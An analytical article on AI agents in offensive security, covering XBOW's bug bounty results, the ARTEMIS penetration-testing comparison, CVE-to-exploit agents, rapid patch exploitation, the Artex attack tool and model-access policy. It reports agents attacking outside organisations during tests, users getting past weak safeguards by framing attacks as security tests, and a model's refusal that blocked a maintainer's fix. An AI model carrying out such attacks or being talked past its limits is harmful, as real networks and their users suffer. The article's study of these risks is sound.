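In June 2025, XBOW announced that it ranked first in the US on HackerOne, a platform where companies run bug bounties. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* says the tool had submitted nearly 1,060 reports. The companies had fixed 130 of the flaws and accepted another 303 without fixing them. Most of those 303 came from disclosure programmes, which take reports but usually pay nothing. Another 158 reports were new or awaiting review.

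Of the rest, the companies marked 208 as duplicates of earlier reports and 209 as "informative", meaning that they didn't plan to act on them. Another 36 were "not applicable", most of them closed by XBOW's own team. Overall, the companies had accepted about 41% of the reports and fixed 12%. Duplicates usually describe real flaws that someone else reported first. If we count them all as real, about 72% of the reports with a decision were sound. That is a good result, but it contradicts XBOW's statement in the same post that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners".

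XBOW's staff were involved before and after the tool searched for flaws, although the company described it as needing no human input. They helped to interpret each company's rules about what outsiders could attack, and one company removed XBOW for breaking its ban on automatic scanners. De Moor said in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* that engineers adjusted the system when a task took more than 100 attempts. XBOW's security team also reviewed every report before sending it, as HackerOne required.

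Gibler, who was still at Semgrep, liked the real-world test. He wrote in tl;dr sec's *AI Red Teaming, Detection Engineering Field Manual, Building AppSec Partnerships* that finding bugs that companies accept was more than a benchmark. He also asked about the cost ("Like did each bug cost $1M?"), how often XBOW would find the same bugs twice on the same target, and which types of bug made up the serious reports that companies had accepted.

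XBOW's figures weren't enough to answer that last question. They break down 885 reports from the previous 90 days by severity, with 54 rated critical and 242 high. Companies had accepted only about half that many reports in total, so many of the 885 must have been duplicates, undecided or rejected. De Moor gave CyberScoop a partial answer on cost, saying that XBOW's bounties so far came to less than the cost of running the tool.

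Three issues later, in tl;dr sec's *Prompt Injection in Malware, Preventative Security, Top Bug Bounty War Stories*, Gibler included a critique by Alexandre Zanni. Zanni pointed out that XBOW's first place was only for reputation gained in the US ranking between April and June 2025, not for all time or for critical flaws. He also asked how many false reports the human reviewers had removed. De Moor put the false positive rate at between 0 and 10%, depending on the type of flaw, but XBOW's post does not include a count of rejected reports.

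Gibler doubted that it was fair to compare a company submitting under one username with individuals. He called the XBOW team "super sharp", but said a number of things he saw in AI and application security seemed "not rigorous". Both criticisms hold up well. HackerOne soon separated individuals from companies and other groups in its rankings.

Reputation depends on the volume of accepted work as well as its difficulty, so a tool that finds many modest flaws in a few months can overtake a person who finds a few severe ones. HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* lists separate measures for accuracy (Signal) and severity (Impact), but XBOW based its claim to first place on neither. Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, told CyberScoop that such tools excelled in volume but not yet in business impact. Rankings of this kind also cannot show what a hacker overlooked.

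In August, Waisman (2025) announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* that the tool had also ranked first globally for the second quarter. He wrote that this proved an AI could perform at the highest level of security research, and that XBOW would stop pursuing the rankings. The result shows that XBOW could find many flaws that real companies wanted to hear about. Showing that it performs at the highest level would require comparing it directly with skilled people on the same targets.

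### Ten professionals on the same network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison on a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. With the university's permission, the Stanford-led team paid ten security professionals to attack the network and had several AI agents attack it too, including its own harness, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model hands tasks to other agents, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it.

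The better of two ARTEMIS versions came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten people. Nine of its 11 reports were valid (82%). The other version, which used only GPT-5, came seventh. It also submitted 11 reports, but six were valid (55%). The people submitted 71 reports, and only two were invalid. Eight of the ten people submitted no invalid reports.

The scoring helped the agents because it added points for difficult and serious findings but deducted none for false ones or the time spent checking them. The study's headline cost comparison, $18 an hour against $60 for a professional, uses the version that came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional.

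In one false report, ARTEMIS claimed to have logged in to a website using default passwords. It had received the standard web code for success, but the code meant only that the server had successfully sent it back to the login page. Anyone looking at the screen would have noticed, but ARTEMIS worked through text commands and struggled with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten people found a serious flaw in a tool for controlling Windows machines through a browser, which ARTEMIS missed for the same reason.

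Working in text helped ARTEMIS once. An old server used encryption so outdated that modern browsers would not open its page, and the people who tried gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS set their command-line tool to ignore the problem and broke in.

The human testers had ten hours each, while a normal test lasts one or two weeks. The university's IT staff also knew about the experiment and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. With ten people and one run of each agent, whoever came second could easily have come fourth. The gap in false reports is harder to explain by chance, because all five agent set-ups that submitted anything had some invalid reports, while most of the human testers had none.

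## Turning known flaws into attacks, and the race to patch

Attackers as well as defenders can use a CVE entry to locate a flaw. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested how much such an entry helps an AI agent. They collected 15 known flaws in open-source software, 14 from the CVE catalogue and one from an academic paper, and recreated them on isolated machines. Their agent, only 91 lines of code around OpenAI's GPT-4, could browse websites, search the web, run commands and write files.

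Given a description of each flaw, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) in at least one of five attempts. Without the description, it exploited only one (7%). Nine other models failed every time, even with the description. GPT-4's individual attempts with the description succeeded 40% of the time and cost $3.52 each, or about $8.80 per working exploit. Fang and colleagues estimated that a human expert would cost $25, assuming the job takes half an hour.

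There are good reasons to discount the 87%. Fifteen flaws is a small sample, and the team could include only those it managed to reproduce. The agent could also search the web, so it may sometimes have found an existing exploit instead of working one out. Eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model is unlikely to have learned about them in training, but the agent could still have found exploits for them online. The team also reported that two popular scanners exploited none of the flaws, but that comparison means little because the scanners couldn't run on several of the targets and aren't built to exploit flaws unaided.

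The 7% is also less reassuring than it looks. Without the description, GPT-4 correctly identified five of the 15 flaws, though it could exploit only one of them. An attacker using an N-day has no reason to work without the description, because it is public.

### Cheaper exploits for harder targets

Gibler has followed this line of work since 2025. In CyberGym, a benchmark built from known flaws in open-source software, an agent receives a description of a flaw and the code that contains it, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on about 18% of the tasks in mid-2025, and Anthropic reported about 50% for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. According to the security vendor Pixee (2026), the Chinese lab Zhipu announced in August 2026 that its GLM-5.3 had taken first place on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 trailed both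 models on other security tests.

CyberGym requires only a trigger, not a working exploit. In September 2025, tl;dr sec's *AI Automates CVE -> Exploit, Apple Defeats Memory Corruption, Moar NPM Backdoors* covered two systems that went further. For one, Efi Weiss and Nahman Khayet had Claude Sonnet 4 read a CVE's public advisory and the code change that fixed it, then build a vulnerable test application and an exploit. Their system ran each exploit against both the vulnerable and the repaired version, because an exploit that works on both isn't using the flaw in question. They produced 14 working exploits, each taking 10 to 15 minutes and costing about $1. Gibler asked how many CVEs they had tried, since 14 successes out of 20 would mean something very different from 14 out of 500.

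Saad Ullah and his co-authors ran the other system, CVE-GENIE, on 841 CVEs from 2024 and 2025. It reproduced 428 of them (51%) with a verifiable exploit, at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE. If that average includes the failures, each success cost about $5.44, which is still trivial for an attacker. Gibler concluded that defenders would have to roll out patches and detect attacks faster.

Anthropic then tried a harder target, the Linux kernel. In April 2026, tl;dr sec #323 reported that Anthropic's researchers gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in the kernel, and the model picked out 40 as potentially exploitable. The researchers asked it to write an exploit for each of the 40 that would raise an attacker's privileges on the machine, using additional flaws if necessary. More than half of the attempts succeeded, so the model exploited at least 21 of the original 100 flaws.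 The experiment can't show how many of the 60 rejected flaws a better attacker could have used.

Three issues later, tl;dr sec's *AI Auto Exploiting Vulnerabilities, GitHub RCE, Autonomous Cloud Hacking Agent* described MOAK, a system by Niv Hoffman, Yair Saban and others that did something similar with publicly available models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. One agent collects the flaw's description and the code changes, another works out how to exploit the flaw, and a third builds a copy of the vulnerable system. A fourth writes the exploit, and a judge checks that the exploit works and that the copy is realistic. MOAK succeeded on 174 of 178 flaws, all published after the models' training data ended.

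That 98% comes from a favourable sample. MOAK's targets were open-source entries in a catalogue of flaws that attackers had already exploited, so every one was exploitable, and somebody may have published the method. CVE-GENIE's targets were whatever was in the CVE catalogue, so the percentages from these tests don't measure one steady improvement. The change in difficulty is clearer, since GPT-4 mostly attacked small web applications in 2024, while Mythos Preview attacked a kernel with defences designed to stop this kind of exploit.

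### Ten minutes after the fix

A patch describes the flaw it fixes, often more precisely than the CVE does. In September 2026, tl;dr sec's *Bug Rumors → Exploits, Version Control DFIR, Agentic Worms* reported that Anil Madhavapeddy had opened a pull request (a public proposal to change code) to fix a path traversal flaw in cohttp, a web library for the programming language OCaml. Within ten minutes, his own web server was receiving attempts to exploit that flaw.

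Madhavapeddy also tested how much information an AI would need to write an exploit. Anthropic's Fable refused because of its security restrictions. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, wrote one in under a minute from a vague description.

Maintainers usually keep a serious flaw secret, or under embargo, until the fix is ready. Madhavapeddy argued that this no longer gives them much time if a rumour is enough for an agent to find the flaw. He considered three alternatives and found a problem with each. GitHub lets maintainers prepare a fix in a private copy of the project, but that copy can't use the project's automated tests. Chrome ships fixes continuously, which is possible because Google controls the whole browser, but a library may be inside a hundred products that its author doesn't control. Large cloud companies can block an attack in their own networks before their customers have patched,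 but open-source projects have no such network.

Nobody has shown that an AI sent the requests behind the ten-minute figure, and a person can easily write a path traversal request by hand. The experiment with DeepSeek doesn't depend on who sent them, though. The summary in tl;dr sec repeats the claim that exploitation now comes before the patch on average, which one incident can't establish.

Gibler called the speed "insane" and explained why it worried him. AI is helping people discover flaws faster, and it can quickly turn a patch or even a hint into an exploit. Writing and checking a fix still takes human effort, and users are slow to install it. Each fixed flaw therefore goes through a period when attackers know about it but many systems remain exposed. Faster discovery creates more of these periods, and faster exploitation makes each one more dangerous.

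His newsletter has examples of uneven patching. GitHub fixed a serious flaw in its website within six hours of a report from the security firm Wiz, but customers who run GitHub's software on their own servers had to install the update themselves. Microsoft took much longer to patch a flaw in its Copilot assistant. According to a sponsor's blurb in tl;dr sec #343, the security firm Varonis reported it in December 2025 and Microsoft shipped patches on August 18, 2026.

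Keeping a fix quiet doesn't help much either. Commenting on Artem Dinaburg's virtual machine experiment, Gibler was impressed that models find and use security fixes even when programmers haven't labelled them as such. The same issue of tl;dr sec quoted a warning that older Linux distributions wait too long for patches and that users should assume these systems are vulnerable.

### What followed

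Gibler predicted on September 10 that the problem "may hit hard over the next few months". Five weeks later, attackers began trying to exploit PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws that let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. The flaws are in PHP, the programming language behind WordPress and much of the web. Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) describes a leak of technical details before PHP released its fixes on October 21. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17 and reports mass activity soon after the fixes. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

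The damage was smaller than people had feared. Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had confirmed that attackers had exploited the flaws, but that researchers had not seen successful mass attacks by October 27. A day later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries. PHP2Shell supports Gibler's point about the gap before patching, but it is weak evidence about AI, because a leak of technical details would have helped human attackers too.

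The evidence about AI is much stronger for Artex, an open-source tool that lets any language model run attacks through a team of agents. Its developer, a Chinese security engineer, released it in August as a tool for testing defences. He later said malicious users had abused it. He denied responsibility and removed it from GitHub, but copies continued to circulate. The FBI issued an alert about it on November 13 (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). Some intrusions had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI said the tool let people with little technical skill attack several targets at once.

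Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) reports 2,557 systems that had hosted the tool, 1,608 of them live and publicly accessible. Some may belong to legitimate testers. Red Code's *Chinese hackers use ARTEX AI in automated attacks against 200 orgs* (2026) reports CrowdStrike's finding that Chinese state-linked hackers used Artex against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries. CrowdStrike confirmed at least nine compromises. The confirmed cases are under 5% of the targets, but a cheap automated campaign can be worthwhile even with a low success rate.

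Gibler had been covering malicious use of AI for months. In tl;dr sec's *How Adversaries Use AI, Skill Issues, Using IDEs for C2*, he summarised Google's report of the first zero-day that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The flaw bypassed two-factor login in a popular web administration tool, and the attacker was disrupted before exploiting it widely. In spring 2026, criminals were also using Anthropic's Claude Code in campaigns lasting several weeks, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026). Gibler titled issue #347, in September, *AI Agents Hacking Companies for $25*, and led with Artex in #354, the day before the FBI's alert. AI companies' own agents have also attacked outside organisations during tests, including agents from OpenAI, Gibler's employer. He disclosed in tl;dr sec's *OpenAI and Hugging Face, Accelerating EDR Evasion,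 Google's Mantis* that he had helped with OpenAI's public account of one attack.

His prediction was partly right. AI-driven attacks became a serious problem within about two months, but the documented Artex campaigns also relied on ordinary methods that patching doesn't stop, such as guessing passwords and scanning for stolen logins.

David Burkett had made a related argument in April, and Gibler included it in #326. Attackers often succeed without any new flaw, and defenders don't need a separate alarm for every exploit. There may be thousands of ways to take over Microsoft Office, but if Office suddenly starts a command-line program, something is probably wrong whichever flaw the attacker used. The FBI's description of Artex partly supports him, because the tool makes so many attempts that it sets off alarms. But it also works too fast for many defenders to respond.

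Adan Alvarez's experiment shows how little time defenders may have. He gave Claude Code a leaked key to a test Amazon cloud account he had set up. In 7 of 12 runs, it reached and copied the protected data in about a minute. Amazon's activity logs can take five minutes to arrive, so an alarm based on them could go off after the theft. Gibler said he hadn't thought much about this problem before.

### Fixing more and fixing faster

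Gibler would rather make whole classes of flaw impossible than fix them one at a time. That was his aim at Semgrep, and it explains his excitement about Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement, which he covered in #296. The protection, built into the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air, gives each block of memory a secret tag, and a program can use the block only if its own tag matches. If picread ran on such a phone, the second row of pixels would reach memory with a different tag and the phone would block it, even if nobody knew about the mistake in the multiplication. Gibler thought the protection might be the biggest improvement in consumer device security for some time.

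Such protection takes years to reach most people because they have to buy new devices, and it doesn't address missing access checks. Gibler therefore also wants maintainers and companies to sort reports and install fixes faster, as he wrote in tl;dr sec #336 in response to the mass release by "bikini".

AI can do some of that work. Google has connected CodeMender, an AI agent that writes patches, to OSS-Fuzz, its fuzzing service for open-source projects. When the fuzzer finds a crash, CodeMender looks for the cause, writes a fix and checks that the program still works. tl;dr sec #340 noted that Google's engineers were reviewing every patch by hand during the trial. Such review is sensible, but it means the number of fixes still depends on how many patches people can review.

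Thomas Ptacek warned about that limit in his essay. Maintainers already complained about false reports, but he expected AI to overwhelm them with verified reports of serious flaws. Maintainers can close a false report once someone disproves it, but a real one requires a fix, a release and often a long effort to get other projects to adopt it. Better triage helps with false positives but only makes this problem more visible.

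Funding has so far favoured discovery. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing with $100 million in credits for its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Gibler praised the size of the investment. Participants can use the credits to find flaws and write patches, but not to pay a maintainer to review the patches. Gibler's team at OpenAI works towards a similar goal through Patch the Planet. The programme should help projects that lack security staff, and it also shows potential customers what OpenAI's models can do.

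### Whether bug bounties will survive

HackerOne paused its Internet Bug Bounty, which paid for reports of flaws in open-source software, because AI had helped people find flaws faster than projects could fix them.

Luke Stephens, a bug bounty hunter known as Hakluke, thinks bounties will survive. In the essay Gibler covered in #336, he accepted that anyone with a subscription to a leading model can now find critical bugs that once took years of experience to find. Supply has risen, demand hasn't, and payouts have fallen. But hunters were already competing with companies' security teams, each other's automation and start-ups such as XBOW, so he wasn't very worried that the platforms might use hunters' reports to train a competitor. He advised hunters to look for types of bug that others neglect, or to turn their tools into companies.

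He worried more about cost. Top bug hunters spend hundreds or thousands of dollars a month on models. Bug bounties have let talented people anywhere enter the profession with little more than a computer, and that may end if they have to pay so much to compete.

Gibler called the essay "thoughtful" and later reached a similar conclusion himself, that the best researchers are making more money than ever with AI while newcomers find it harder to break in. #345 linked to Arvin Shivram's account of earning $500,000 in bounties by using an AI to find bugs in Google's systems. Gibler also expects the platforms to build their own agents, first to sort reports and then to hunt for bugs, because software has better profit margins than independent contractors. Stephens is probably right that companies will keep paying for bugs that matter to them. But if much of the money goes to automated businesses,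 including the platforms, bug bounties will last longer in name than as a career for independent researchers.

### Who should have the strongest models

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, Gibler predicted that the models best at cybersecurity would mostly go to "trusted parties" because of the risk of abuse. He was glad the labs took the risk seriously. By June, when he announced his move to OpenAI, he was aiming for broad access. Two issues later, he featured OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5-Cyber.

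These positions don't strictly contradict each other. In April he was forecasting what labs would do, and a lab can vet its users and still admit many of them. But he also approved of the restrictions, which is hard to reconcile with broad access unless "trusted" users can include thousands of small companies and volunteer maintainers. His new employer also earns more if they are included. The practical disagreement is over how many people should get access, and how soon.

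The argument for limiting access to a small group is that it gives defenders a head start. Nearly all the flaws Mythos Preview found were still unpatched in April, and a public release would have let attackers look for the same ones. But any head start may be short. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 American and Chinese models as attackers on a realistic company network, and both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed every stage of the attack. Booz Allen expected most models to be able to do the same within six months.

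The forecast looked dated within a month, when XBOW's Albert Ziegler and Steve Buckley described OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as "Mythos-Like Hacking, Open to All". On XBOW's own benchmark of real flaws, GPT-5.5 missed 10%, compared with 18% for Opus 4.6 and 40% for GPT-5.

Broad access also makes sense because attackers have alternatives. The FBI found that Artex users mostly chose DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, which showed no noticeable safeguards when users presented an attack as a security test. Researchers have built an experimental worm that carries its own open-weight model and runs it on the machines it infects, so no AI company could have cut it off. It reached 61.8% of a 33-machine test network in seven days. Meanwhile, Fable's restrictions stopped Madhavapeddy from testing a flaw he was fixing. Ptacek feared that governments would also write rules that hinder defenders more than attackers.

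Refusing to give maintainers what they can get from DeepSeek in under a minute protects nobody. Restricting a model is much easier to justify when it is well ahead of anything attackers can get elsewhere, provided the lab uses the time before they catch up to give access to the people who have to write the patches.
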